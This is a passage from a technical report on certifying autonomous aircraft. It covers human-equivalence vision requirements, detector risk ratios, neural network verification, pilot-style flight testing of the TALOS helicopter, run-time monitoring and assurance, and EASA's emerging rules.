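This needs a measure of how much an image has changed. Counting altered pixels works badly, because people hardly notice some large changes in pixel values. The researchers define the visual change Δ using two existing measures of image quality:

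- Δ = 0 if people cannot see the change, or if it improves the image
- Δ = 1 − VIF otherwise

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original's visual information a copy keeps. It is 1 for a perfect copy and falls towards 0, so a Δ of 0.9 is a severe change.

The researchers then state two requirements. Correctness preservation means that the machine is at least as accurate on degraded images as on the originals, as long as the change is within a limit t:

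accuracy(f, images with Δ ≤ t) ≥ accuracy(f, originals)

Prediction preservation means that the machine keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong. Let agreement be the share of images for which its answer stays the same after the change. With a separate limit u, and a very small change ε for comparison, the requirement is

agreement(f, Δ ≤ u) ≥ agreement(f, Δ ≤ ε)

Engineers can check this on images that nobody has labelled.

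To find the limits, the researchers recruited about 2,000 people online. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and the participants said whether it showed a car. Nobody saw more than one version of the same image. The researchers tested eight kinds of change, each with 1,000 pairs of original and degraded images. Five people judged each image, which gave 80,000 answers. The researchers set each limit at the point where people's performance dropped by a statistically significant amount.

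| Change to the image | Limit for correct answers (t) | Limit for unchanged answers (u) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Random noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shifted red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Random colour changes | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Hu and colleagues then tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. On ordinary photographs the classifiers came close, losing at most about half a percentage point of accuracy. On a set of very low-resolution images, one classifier lost eight points of accuracy when the contrast changed. Another ranked second of seven for accuracy on compressed images but last for prediction preservation, because compression changed many of its individual answers even though its overall accuracy stayed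 fairly high.

The test was also very strict. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, scored 99.53% on the original images and 99.08% on noisy ones. To pass with 95% confidence, its score on the noisy images had to exceed its original score by 1.645 standard deviations, or about one percentage point. With that much uncertainty, even a perfect score would have failed. Larger batches of test images would reduce the uncertainty, and a regulator could also allow a small loss of accuracy.

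### A blind detector would pass

Both requirements compare the machine's performance on degraded images with its own performance on clear ones, not with a person's. In Hu and colleagues' example of correctness preservation, a classifier passes after getting one in three original images and one in three degraded images right. A detector that answered "no aircraft" to every image would meet both requirements, because fog would never change its answer. An engineer must therefore add a minimum detection rate on clear images, which the experiment does not supply.

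The limits also depend on the size of the experiment. With more participants, the researchers could detect smaller drops in human performance, so the limits would tend to be lower and the machine would have to cope with only milder changes.

Engineers also cannot apply the limits directly to aviation. Hu and colleagues found that the limits held for other images from the same collection but not for a different collection. The limit for frost, t, was 0.84 for ordinary photographs and 0.61 for low-resolution images. Aircraft detection would need its own experiment, with pilots looking at views from the air in haze, glare and rain.

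Hu's participants also had a different task from a pilot's. They knew where to look and had to classify what they saw, whereas a pilot has to search a wide view over many seconds, helped by movement against the background. The researchers left out changes over time because single images cannot show them.

Engineers would also have to measure visual change, Δ, around the aircraft rather than across the whole image. AirTrack, an aircraft detector developed at Carnegie Mellon University, can reliably track an aircraft about 14 pixels across. A square of that size covers less than 0.02% of the detector's 1,224-by-1,024 image. A raindrop on the lens could hide the aircraft completely while Δ for the whole image stayed close to zero.

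### ViSafe's guarantee and its detector

*Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) describes a collision-avoidance system for small drones that combines AirTrack with a controller designed to guarantee separation. The 1.6-kilogram unit finds other aircraft with six cameras, without using radar or radio broadcasts.

The controller calculates a number, h, from the distance between the two aircraft and the speed at which they are closing. It is negative when they are safely apart. At each step, the controller chooses the change in speed and heading that is closest to the original plan and satisfies

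rate of change of h ≤ −0.2 h

If h is −1, it may rise by at most 0.2 per second. At −0.1 the limit is 0.02 per second, and at zero h may not rise at all. So h never becomes positive, and the aircraft stay apart. Engineers call a function used this way a control barrier function.

The guarantee assumes that the other aircraft flies straight and does not react, and that the drone always has a suitable manoeuvre within its physical limits. It also assumes that the cameras never miss the other aircraft, which Kapoor and colleagues concede is not true in the real world.

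A simple formula shows how much this matters. Consider encounters that would all end in a near miss if nobody reacted. Let q be the probability that the detector fails to report the other aircraft in time, and c the probability of a near miss when it does report it in time. Then

risk ratio = q + (1 − q) · c

A proof about the controller can reduce c to zero, but that still leaves a risk ratio of q, and only evidence about the detector can show how large q is.

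For ViSafe, q was probably large in some encounters. The researchers simulated 12,000 encounters in different weather and lighting. The risk ratio was 0.10 when the other aircraft was above the horizon and 0.91 when it was below the horizon, against the ground, so the system prevented hardly any near misses in the second case. According to Kapoor and colleagues, this is mainly because the detector cannot keep track of an aircraft when the background changes quickly.

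The overall ratio was 0.51 because half of the encounters were below the horizon. If three-quarters had been above it, the same system would have scored about 0.30. That score can't be compared with the F3442 limit for small drones, which is also 0.30, because ViSafe must have counted only much closer passes as near misses. Its average closest distances were about 28 to 72 metres, well inside the 500 feet (152 metres) that F3442 uses.

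Flight tests gave similar results. The drone avoided a near miss in all six flights when the other aircraft was above the horizon, but in only two of six when it was below. The drone also succeeded in both flights at the highest closing speed, 144 km/h. These samples are small, and even six successes in six flights are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 39%.

Kapoor and colleagues write that false alarms can disrupt the controller, and they filter the detections to reduce them, but they do not report a false-alarm rate. ViSafe's detector runs eight times a second, or 28,800 times an hour. If, hypothetically, one run in 10,000 produced a false alarm that survived the filter, the drone would dodge a nonexistent aircraft about three times an hour. If it also met a real conflict once in 100 hours, it would make nearly 300 needless manoeuvres for each necessary one.

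### Detectors and pilots in the same sky

Kapoor and colleagues did not test pilots on the same encounters, so any comparison between ViSafe and human sight is rough. They estimate that ViSafe's cameras can reliably detect an aircraft at up to about 163 times the aircraft's frontal diagonal. That is 287 metres for one of the drones in their tests and 525 metres for another, which leaves 13 or 14 seconds before a head-on collision. AirTrack's reliability figures come from tests against a Bell 407 helicopter with a diagonal of 4.27 metres. By the same formula, ViSafe should detect this helicopter at about 700 metres (2,300 feet) with a probability of 95%.

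ASSURE's pilots saw a helicopter in only a quarter of the head-on encounters, at an average distance of about 2,700 feet. If both sets of figures held in the same conditions, the pilots who saw the helicopter would have seen it slightly before the software detected it, but the software would have missed it far less often. This comparison is doubtful because the software's figure would not hold for a helicopter below the horizon. A fair test would mount the cameras on the pilots' aircraft, so that both face the same traffic and weather, and would count false alarms as well as sightings.

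Commercial claims are harder to compare. Aerospace Testing International reports that PilotEye, a camera system from Avidyne and Daedalean, can detect a Cessna 172 at two miles and a drone of up to 20 pounds at a few hundred yards. Two miles is nearly twice the median sighting distance for pilots in the 1986 trial. But the claim doesn't include a detection probability, and some of those pilots saw the Cessna from much farther away than average. AOPA says PilotEye might spot a glider before the glider's pilot sees the other aircraft, but presents this as the system's promise, not as a test result.

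PilotEye is meant to help a pilot who is also looking out. AIN (2025) reported in June that Daedalean was seeking approval for it, and for a helicopter version, at design assurance level C, the level for software whose failure would have "major" consequences. Regulators had completed two of four audits, and the company expected approval by the end of 2025. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager said an AI-based traffic detector might be certified early in 2026. A failure would have worse consequences without a pilot to catch what the detector misses, so the regulator would probably require a higher assurance level.

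### Finding the runway

Engineers also want cameras to guide aircraft to a landing. Aviation Week reports in *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* that EASA and Daedalean completed a joint project on this. Daedalean describes another joint project, with the FAA, on landing with neural networks.

Requirements for detecting a runway are easier to specify than those for detecting an aircraft in one respect, because a runway does not move. Surveyors know the positions of its corners to within centimetres, so if test instruments record the camera's position and direction, an engineer can calculate where the runway should appear in each image. The requirement can then set a numerical limit, such as an error of less than three metres in the aircraft's estimated sideways position. With lenses like ViSafe's, a one-pixel error at 3 km corresponds to about 1.3 metres.

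A proof can then show that the aircraft lands on the runway whenever the error stays below the limit, and flight tests can estimate how often the error exceeds it. But successive images from one approach are very similar. If a shadow causes a large error in one image, it will probably do so in the next hundred, so a thousand images from a single approach provide far less evidence than a thousand approaches.

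The numerical requirement also assumes that the runway is visible and open. If fog hides the runway, the detector must report that it cannot find one. It also must not mistake a taxiway or a straight road for a runway. Specifying these requirements takes a definition of what a runway looks like, which was the original problem.

### What a proof about a neural network covers

Engineers can prove some properties of a neural network mathematically. The most common is robustness, which means that no small change to a particular image x changes the answer:

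f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε

Suppose a detector takes the brightness of two pixels, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and reports an aircraft if 2a − b is more than 0.5. For an image with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the score is 0.8. If each pixel may change by up to 0.05, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.65. This is still above 0.5, so one calculation shows that the detector reports an aircraft for all of the infinitely many images in that range. If each pixel may change by up to 0.15, the score can fall to 0.35, so the detector is not robust to changes of that size.

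Real networks have many layers and millions of connections. A verification program can carry the range of possible values through each layer in the same way, but the ranges tend to become too wide. The program may then fail to prove a property that is true. Exact methods avoid this but can take far too long on large networks.

Even a successful proof does not come close to showing human-level recognition. It covers changes to the chosen image, not to the other images the camera will record, and it does not show that the original answer was right. According to Hu and colleagues, existing checks allow only changes that people can barely notice, whereas people also recognise objects after large changes in lighting or contrast.

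For distant aircraft, robustness can be the wrong requirement. Suppose the sky has a brightness of 0.50 and a faint aircraft 0.47. If each pixel may change by up to ε = 0.05, the permitted changes include brightening the aircraft to match the sky, which leaves an empty sky. A detector that finds the aircraft and is robust to all permitted changes must also report an aircraft in that empty sky. An engineer could choose a smaller ε, but the proof would then cover even fewer of the changes that real weather causes.

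Verification can also handle a single realistic change, such as darkening the whole image, and an experiment like Hu's could supply the limit for that change. Hu and colleagues checked their requirements by testing random samples rather than by proof, so their method measures how often a network fails but does not rule failures out.

### When people see better, and when machines do

Hu and colleagues show pictures of cars with reduced contrast, blur or noise that people recognise easily but ResNet50 gets wrong. Their approach is designed for such cases, which a proof about tiny changes would not cover. But the blurred picture has a visual change of 0.985, just over the 0.98 limit for blur, so ResNet50's failure on it would not count under their requirement, even though they consider the car easy to recognise. The limit comes from an average over many pictures, so it is too strict for some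 and too lenient for others.

Whether a drone's vision is equivalent to a pilot's can depend on whether the two are compared case by case or on average. If the drone's camera misses an aircraft that any pilot would see through light haze, the drone fails the case-by-case comparison, but it might still have fewer collisions than a pilot on average. Even then, a regulator would have good reason to worry about the miss, because the pilot of the other aircraft might be relying on the drone to give way.

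At night, by contrast, the human limit requires almost nothing of the machine, because people soon fail to see an unlit aircraft as the light fades. An infrared camera or radar might detect the aircraft easily, but the requirement does not take this ability into account. Radar also produces no ordinary picture to show the participants. These problems will matter more if Avidyne adds infrared or radar to PilotEye, which Aerospace Testing International mentions as a possible later option.

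Under prediction preservation, an improvement can count as a failure. Suppose a detector misses an aircraft in a hazy image but finds it once the contrast improves. Δ is zero because the change made the image better, so the requirement is that the detector give the same answer as before, and finding the aircraft violates it.

Human tolerance is useful as a minimum for cameras in daylight, but the main requirement should specify how well the system performs the task. For example, the aircraft might have to detect 95% of light aircraft at two miles, by day and by night, with at most one false alarm in 100 hours. Such a requirement applies equally to cameras, radar and pilots. Somebody still has to choose the numbers and decide which weather and backgrounds the tests include.

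### What EASA asks for

European regulators are taking a similar approach. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that an AI system performs its intended function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, the conditions it is designed for. Developers must show that their data are representative and correctly labelled, test the system's robustness, and monitor its performance in service. The agency wants "an appropriate level of performance" but does not define that level by human eyesight.

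EASA accepts that requirements may not fully describe how a learned system behaves, so its "learning assurance" approach extends scrutiny beyond the finished program to the data and training. Aviation Today (2021) quotes the agency as saying that the main challenge is to guarantee adequate performance on data the system has not encountered. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) explains that developers must also define an operational design domain for the learned component itself. For an aircraft detector, this might set limits on visibility, light and the size of the other aircraft. Engineers can then state which conditions the evidence covers, and a monitor can check for conditions outside those limits.

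Developers can largely choose how to produce the evidence, since EASA does not specify which tools and processes to use, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). A company could include a human experiment like Hu's in its case, but would have to persuade EASA that the experiment is relevant.

The rules are not final. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It covers AI that assists people or works with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

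So far, only draft guidance covers systems that work without a person present. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a new version of its concept paper that covers this "advanced automation" for the first time, and took comments until 12 August.

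## Pilot-style tests, layered certification and run-time monitoring

Regulators license human pilots without a complete specification of good flying. An examiner watches a candidate perform a few manoeuvres, and a candidate who passes may then fly in situations the test did not cover. Engineers could try to approve software in the same way. They could also split the pilot's job into parts and look for evidence suited to each, or let unproven software fly while a simpler monitor stops it from doing anything dangerous.

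### Testing software as the US Navy tests pilots

To qualify as a helicopter aircraft commander in the US Navy or Marine Corps, a pilot completes a syllabus that includes 17 events totalling 36 flight hours and goes before an oral board. The commanding officer then decides whether to qualify the pilot, a decision that rests on trust. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* (Costello and Xu, 2020) considers one of the commander's tasks, landing at a site that has not been prepared for helicopters. Pilots assess such a site with the SWEEP checklist: size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route, and power.

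Costello and Xu interviewed senior officers who qualify commanders, followed junior pilots through the process, and turned the checklist into a specification that they examined with the proof assistant PVS. Four officers agreed that the resulting procedure adequately modelled a qualified commander's behaviour, provided its assumptions were valid. Costello and Xu acknowledge that those assumptions contain judgement calls. For example, a procedure can require a clear landing zone, but a person or system still has to decide whether a bush counts as an obstacle.

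Costello, Jewell and Xu (2020), in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, examined data from 21 flights of a UH-1 helicopter between December 2017 and May 2018. TALOS, a program Aurora Flight Sciences had built as a technology demonstration, chose the landing spots using a laser scanner. A test pilot on board could take over at any time. The researchers later scored the flights as if they had been the two stages of a naval test programme.

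Developmental testing, the first stage, checks a system against its contract. On six flights at Quantico in Virginia, TALOS had to find a landing spot that was large enough, clear of obstacles and sloped by less than three degrees. It also had to notice an 18-inch equipment case, and to abandon the approach when someone drove a golf cart into the landing zone. The researchers set the pass mark at 25 autonomous landings, without the pilot having to abort any approach for violating the requirements. TALOS passed with 33 landings.

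The pilot still took over several times. TALOS stopped searching as soon as it found a spot that met its requirements, and two of its choices were too close to a road or to people on the ground. On another flight, the pilot landed closer to senior Marine officers who were waiting to see the helicopter. TALOS had no access to that information.

Operational testing, the second stage, examines whether a system suits its mission in realistic conditions. The researchers used 15 flights at Twentynine Palms, a Marine base in the Californian desert, for this stage. The score depended mostly on whether the pilot agreed with the software's choices. TALOS made 46 landings according to the text, or 47 according to the score sheet. One was in a full brownout, where the rotors raise so much dust that the crew cannot see the ground.

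TALOS treated anything taller than 11 inches as an obstacle, including shrubs and tumbleweeds that a pilot would expect the rotor wash to blow away. When Marines marked a landing spot with sandbags, their standard practice, TALOS classed the sandbags as an obstacle and chose another spot. On a flight to deliver water, it had trouble finding an acceptable spot among the foliage, and the pilot had to land manually.

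Costello and colleagues write that none of the software's decisions would have led to an unsafe condition. But the senior officers who qualify commanders all agreed that it could not make decisions reserved for a qualified pilot, and the researchers concluded that the Navy would not clear it for the mission. TALOS might therefore have passed a test of outcome equivalence that counted only accidents, but it clearly failed a test of behavioural equivalence.

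The scoring has weaknesses. The same pilot flew every flight, although a committee of flight-test experts drew the conclusions. On the first desert flight, TALOS rejected a landing zone that the pilot thought he could use, yet the score sheet shows agreement in every column for that day. The sheet apparently covers the spots TALOS chose and omits the ones it rejected, even though the rejections were the main problem.

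### What a check flight shows about a person

Thirty-three good landings are weak statistical evidence, because at 95% confidence they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9% per landing. A human candidate's 17 events would be even weaker evidence, but the Navy accepts them because the officers already know a great deal about people.

Suppose that 95 of the last 100 pilots to pass the syllabus later coped well with an emergency that was not in it. Passing is then good evidence that the next pilot will cope too, because the earlier pilots learned in much the same way and have much the same abilities. A new program has no such predecessors. It may land perfectly 33 times and then fail to recognise a sandbag, because the two abilities are unconnected unless a programmer has linked them.

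*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of what pilot licensing assumes about people. A written exam works for people because they cannot memorise everything and have to reason, whereas software could store all the answers without being able to apply them. Pilots also know that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, notice when a vibration feels wrong, and want to survive. No rule requires a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft still has both wings, but a designer has to make sure the software would detect the loss of one.

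One proposal is to derive software requirements by examining what is tested for a pilot's licence, what is assumed, which rules apply and when a pilot may break them, and which cockpit features depend on the pilot being human. Some human requirements can be dropped, since software has no ego and does not get aggressive. This is a sensible way to find requirements that engineers would otherwise miss. However, people are bad at listing what they take for granted, and it is doubtful that anyone would have thought of tumbleweeds before flying in the desert.

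### Replacing a few flights with many simulations

The best defense of pilot-style testing is that software can take far more tests than a person. Engineers can run copies of the same program on many computers, reset it after each attempt, and simulate failures that would be too dangerous to try in the air. Showing that fewer than one landing in 1,000 fails takes about 3,000 landings without a failure. If each landing takes five minutes, a hundred computers could finish them in two and a half hours. Nobody could test a human pilot this thoroughly, and even if they could, the pilot's performance would vary from day to day.

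Like simulated flight hours, though, these landings test only what the simulator includes. If it had no vegetation, three million landings would have repeated the result from Quantico.

Somebody also has to score the landings. Automatic scoring needs a definition of a good landing spot, and engineers turned to pilot-style tests because they didn't have one. Pilots could score the landings instead. At a minute each, 3,000 landings would take 50 hours, which is feasible, and would support the useful claim that pilots accept at least 99.9% of the software's choices in this simulator. Three million landings would take 50,000 hours. Expert scoring can therefore support a claim of one bad decision in a thousand, but it falls far short of the one-in-a-billion limits that engineers apply to catastrophic failures.

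### Different evidence for reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system's decisions into three layers so that engineers do not need one method for all of them.

| Layer | Example | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | An autopilot | Simulation, tests, proofs about the control system |
| Rules | The rules of the air | Model checking, other proofs, automatic analysis of the code, tests, run-time monitors |
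| Principles | Airmanship | Model checking of the program's explicit reasoning, run-time monitors that can veto a choice |

In the reactions layer, the software responds directly to its surroundings, for example by correcting the aircraft's height after a gust. Engineers can describe these responses with equations and test how well the equations match the real aircraft. In the rules layer, the software follows written rules in normal situations, so engineers can check it with a model checker, as in the Liverpool work. The principles layer is for situations that the rules do not cover, or in which following them would be wrong.

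In one example from Fisher and colleagues, an unmanned aircraft is about to crash and must choose between a populated area and an unpopulated one behind a geofence (a boundary it must not cross). It should cross the geofence and inform air traffic control. In another example, an aircraft must choose between a parked car and the pile of rubbish next to it. Fisher and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the designers ranked such outcomes and verified that an agent followed the ranking when no rule applied.

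A proof of that kind shows that the agent never picks an option when it believes a better one is available. Someone still has to supply the ranking of options, and other software has to predict what each option will lead to. Fisher and colleagues do not try to say what a good decision is. They know of no proposals for testing the principles layer, and they consider the formal methods for it immature. Most of the human competence that remains unspecified is therefore in this layer.

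Dividing the problem lets a regulator accept strong evidence about the autopilot before there is a theory of airmanship. The framework is less convincing about when one layer should take over from another. It reserves principles for exceptional situations, but much airmanship belongs to ordinary flying, and the software may not detect that a situation is exceptional. TALOS handled the sandbags as a routine case because they met its definition of an obstacle, and it applied its obstacle rule correctly. A principles layer would have helped only if something had signalled that the rule did not fit.

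### Monitoring a requirement in flight

Costello and Xu would let the software choose freely within limits based on the SWEEP checklist, and make it revert to predetermined behaviour when it reaches a limit. The regulator then approves the system based on what it will not do. This requires a program that checks during flight whether the software is staying within the limits.

Dutle, Titolo and colleagues (2020), in *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight*, describe a NASA project to generate such monitors for ICAROUS, the autonomy software that Humphrey and Muñoz later examined with a model checker. One requirement is that the aircraft, while flying, stay at least 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from any intruder. An engineer enters it in a tool called FRET, which accepts a restricted form of English with fixed places for the flight mode, the condition, the timing and so on. FRET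 translates the entry into temporal logic, roughly

□ (flying → (horizontal > 250 ∨ vertical > 50))

Another tool, Copilot, turns the formula into a small program that uses a predictable amount of memory and time. During flight, this program receives data from ICAROUS and reports when the formula becomes false.

The translation matters even for a requirement this short. Dutle and colleagues first describe the separation as 250 feet horizontally "and" 50 feet vertically, but write "or" in the requirement. Taken literally, "and" would forbid the aircraft to pass 5,000 feet directly below another, which would make the monitor useless in busy airspace. The formula also rejects a horizontal distance of exactly 250 feet, which "at least" allows, but this difference is harmless.

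A run-time monitor can check only the flight so far. It can detect that an "always" formula has failed, but not that an "eventually" formula has, because the event might still happen. A requirement such as "eventually land" therefore needs a deadline before anyone can monitor it.

Dutle and colleagues state that monitoring detects violations but cannot enforce correct operation. In their design, a violation alerts the operator, who must return the aircraft to a safe state. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) includes the human's response in the proof. Its software copilot warns the pilot of an air taxi that a position sensor is unreliable, and the pilot agrees or disagrees. The paper proves that if the pilot disagrees, the aircraft keeps using that sensor. Its model formally describes the pilot, but only as someone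 who answers messages promptly, and the proof assumes this behaviour. Late or missing answers are left for future work.

On an autonomous flight, nobody can respond to the monitor's alert. The monitor must also act before the formula becomes false, because by the time it is false, the aircraft is already too close.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance adds an automatic response to the monitor. It works as follows:

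1. The main controller, which may be too complex to verify, proposes what the aircraft should do next.
2. The monitor calculates whether a simpler fallback controller could still keep the aircraft safe if the main controller carried on until the next check.
3. If so, a switch passes the main controller's command to the aircraft.
4. If not, the switch gives control to the fallback.

Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the fallback. *GURU* (2026) traces this pattern to the "Simplex architecture", which Sha published in 2001. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. A complex controller normally flies the aircraft, while a second one, based on the control laws of the older and simpler 747, keeps it within limits that engineers already understood.

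The argument for this design is that staying safe for the next few seconds is much easier than flying a mission. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) relies on this difference and treats the timing of the switch as the main problem. Switching too early interrupts the mission unnecessarily, while switching too late may let the aircraft leave its safe limits.

The industry standard is ASTM F3269. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at the design stage. According to its introduction, it also covers off-the-shelf functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards. The previous edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), applied only to unmanned aircraft.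 Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including an FAA engineer, explained the thinking behind the revision.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls the switching design a near-term path to certification. It adds that the revised standard opens the way for filters. A filter, such as ViSafe's control barrier function, alters the main controller's commands instead of replacing the controller. With either design, engineers still have to choose the safety condition and show that the system can maintain it.

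### A geofence as a worked example

Suppose a drone must stay inside a geofence, and its fallback is to brake and hover. It is flying straight at the fence at v metres per second, and its satellite receiver puts the fence d metres away, with an error of up to e metres. Let a be the drone's braking deceleration and b its maximum acceleration. Let τ be the longest time from one check until the brakes take effect if the next check fails.

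In the worst case, the main controller accelerates towards the fence for the whole of τ. The monitor should therefore leave it in control only if

d − e ≥ vτ + ½bτ² + (v + bτ)² / 2a

The first two terms on the right are the distance the drone covers before it starts to brake, and the last is the braking distance from its higher speed. With v = 20, τ = 0.5, b = 3, a = 4 and e = 3, the drone covers 10.4 metres before braking and 57.8 metres while braking. The 3 metres of position error bring the total to about 71 metres, so the fallback has to take over if the receiver shows less than that.

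The proof that the drone stays inside the fence proceeds from one check to the next. The drone starts with enough room to stop. Whenever a check succeeds, the fallback can still stop the drone in time, whatever the main controller does before the next check. Whenever a check fails, the previous one succeeded, so there is still room to stop. The proof assumes nothing about the main controller except b, the limit on acceleration, so it holds even if that controller is a neural network or issues random commands.

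But the guarantee depends on accurate numbers. An engineer who forgot that the drone might accelerate would set the limit at 63 metres, and the drone could cross the fence by 8 metres. If a tailwind reduced the deceleration from 4 to 3 m/s², the drone could overshoot by up to 19 metres even with the 71-metre limit. The proof greatly reduces what flight tests have to cover, but they still have to establish a, b, e and τ.

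The monitor also limits how fast the drone can approach the fence. The drone can't fly towards it at 20 metres per second in the last 71 metres of the permitted area, or at 5 metres per second in about the last 11 metres. A drone that has to inspect a mast near the fence must therefore approach slowly.

Some designs need no fallback that always works. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes one in which a backup controller keeps proposing escape routes and a monitor checks each one. If the backup can't find a new safe route, the aircraft follows the last one that passed until it reaches a state known to be safe. The backup can therefore be a neural network too. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes a design that lets the main controller go beyond the states in which the fallback is known to work, as long as it first demonstrates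 that its plan is safe.

### When the fallback is the wrong thing to do

The geofence monitor guarantees that the drone stays inside the fence, but hovering there may be unsafe, and fixed-wing aircraft can't hover. A hovering drone may be in the path of a helicopter, or its battery may run out over a playground.

A fallback may involve little judgement. According to Costello and colleagues, if the Navy's MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, loses its radio link, it flies to a point chosen before the flight and lands without evaluating the site. This is reasonable if people keep the site clear. If a fuel truck has parked there in the meantime, the Fire Scout will hit it even though the aircraft is working as designed.

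The crashing aircraft example from Fisher and colleagues is a more serious problem for run-time assurance, because the monitor itself causes the harm. A good pilot would be right to cross the geofence to reach empty ground. If the software tried to do the same, a strict geofence monitor would override it and keep the aircraft over the populated area.

An engineer can add an exception for crashes, but then the monitor has to detect that a crash is unavoidable, predict where the aircraft will come down on each side of the fence, and locate the people. Each such exception makes the monitor more like the software that nobody could verify. Adding a second monitor, such as one for other aircraft, raises a similar difficulty, because somebody has to decide which takes priority when one requires the drone to stop and the other requires it to leave.

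Run-time assurance is therefore most convincing when the aircraft has a fallback that is nearly always acceptable, such as hovering low over an empty field. It is much less convincing when the aircraft is far from a landing site, carries people, or can't stop in mid-air.

### Where human equivalence fits in a safety case

None of these methods is enough alone, so engineers combine them in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They divide the main claim into narrower claims and support each with evidence.

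*A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (Hunter, Gohar and colleagues, 2025) proposes generating safety cases automatically when small drones ask to enter controlled airspace. In one of its two examples, the only evidence is that the pilot holds the FAA's certificate for small drones and has enough flight hours. The researchers assume that such a pilot will make the detailed checks without being told to.

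The other example is for pilots who lack that evidence. Here the case has to show separately that wind, gusts, rain, visibility and temperature are within the drone's limits, and that the battery will last. If the manufacturer doesn't state whether the drone can fly in rain, the assumption is that it can't. Hunter and colleagues point out that a real case would need many more weather items than they include.

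In both examples, the pilot's licence lets the safety argument replace a long list of claims about the flight, most of which nobody has to write down, with one claim about a person. When software replaces the pilot, the designer has to write out that list or find a substitute for the licence.

For an autonomous delivery drone, the main claim might be that the flight exposes other people to no more risk than a comparable crewed flight. Three narrower claims could support it:

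- The drone stays inside its permitted area. The evidence is the geofence proof, with tests of braking and position error.
- It avoids other aircraft. The evidence is a risk ratio from simulation, with flight tests of the detector.
- It makes acceptable decisions in all other situations. The evidence is simulated emergencies, pilots' opinions of its choices, and model checking of whatever rules it follows.

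This argument could compare the aircraft with humans in two places. In the main claim, the comparison is about outcomes and can be stated as a target number. In the last of the narrower claims, "acceptable" could mean "what a competent pilot would decide", and the claim would then serve the same purpose as a pilot's licence. This last claim is the weakest part of the argument, because "all other situations" has no boundary and the evidence covers only samples of them. A diagram of the safety case uses the same kind of box for a claim supported by 33 landings as for one supported by a proof, so a reader has to examine the evidence as well as the structure.

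The designer can narrow this claim by restricting the operation, just as restrictions can remove exceptions from the rules of the air. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) recommends monitoring in flight whether the aircraft stays within such restrictions and whether the designers' assumptions about the environment hold.

In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018) propose building the safety case's assumptions into the aircraft so that it can check whether it is still within the bounds of its certificate. For example, if a sensor is supposed to report 20 times a second and the rate drops to 10, the software can conclude that the sensor has failed and stop relying on it. They admit that it is harder to detect a sensor that reports on time but gives wrong values. Their method also can't detect a hazard that is missing from the safety case,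 so it shares a limitation they criticise in current certification, which assumes that engineers can identify every hazard in advance.

### What regulators have accepted

The FAA allowed the TALOS helicopter to fly under an experimental certificate, on condition that a qualified helicopter commander was on board for every flight, autonomous or not, so a licensed pilot could cover for any decision the software might get wrong. The UK instead restricts the operation, through reserved areas and case-by-case approvals. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* describes a similar approach by EASA and JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, in which approval depends on limits to height, speed and location as well as on the aircraft. The FAA's 2025 proposal for flights beyond the operator's line of sight would keep human supervisors.

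All of these arrangements either leave judgement to people or reduce the need for it, and none treats a successful flight test of software as equivalent to a pilot's licence.

Engineers have also used run-time assurance on much faster aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports putting control barrier functions on the VISTA F-16, a research version of the fighter jet. This is evidence that such filters can work on a demanding aircraft, but a research programme doesn't have to meet the requirements of a civil type certificate. According to *GURU*, the American and European standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing a joint standard for learned components.
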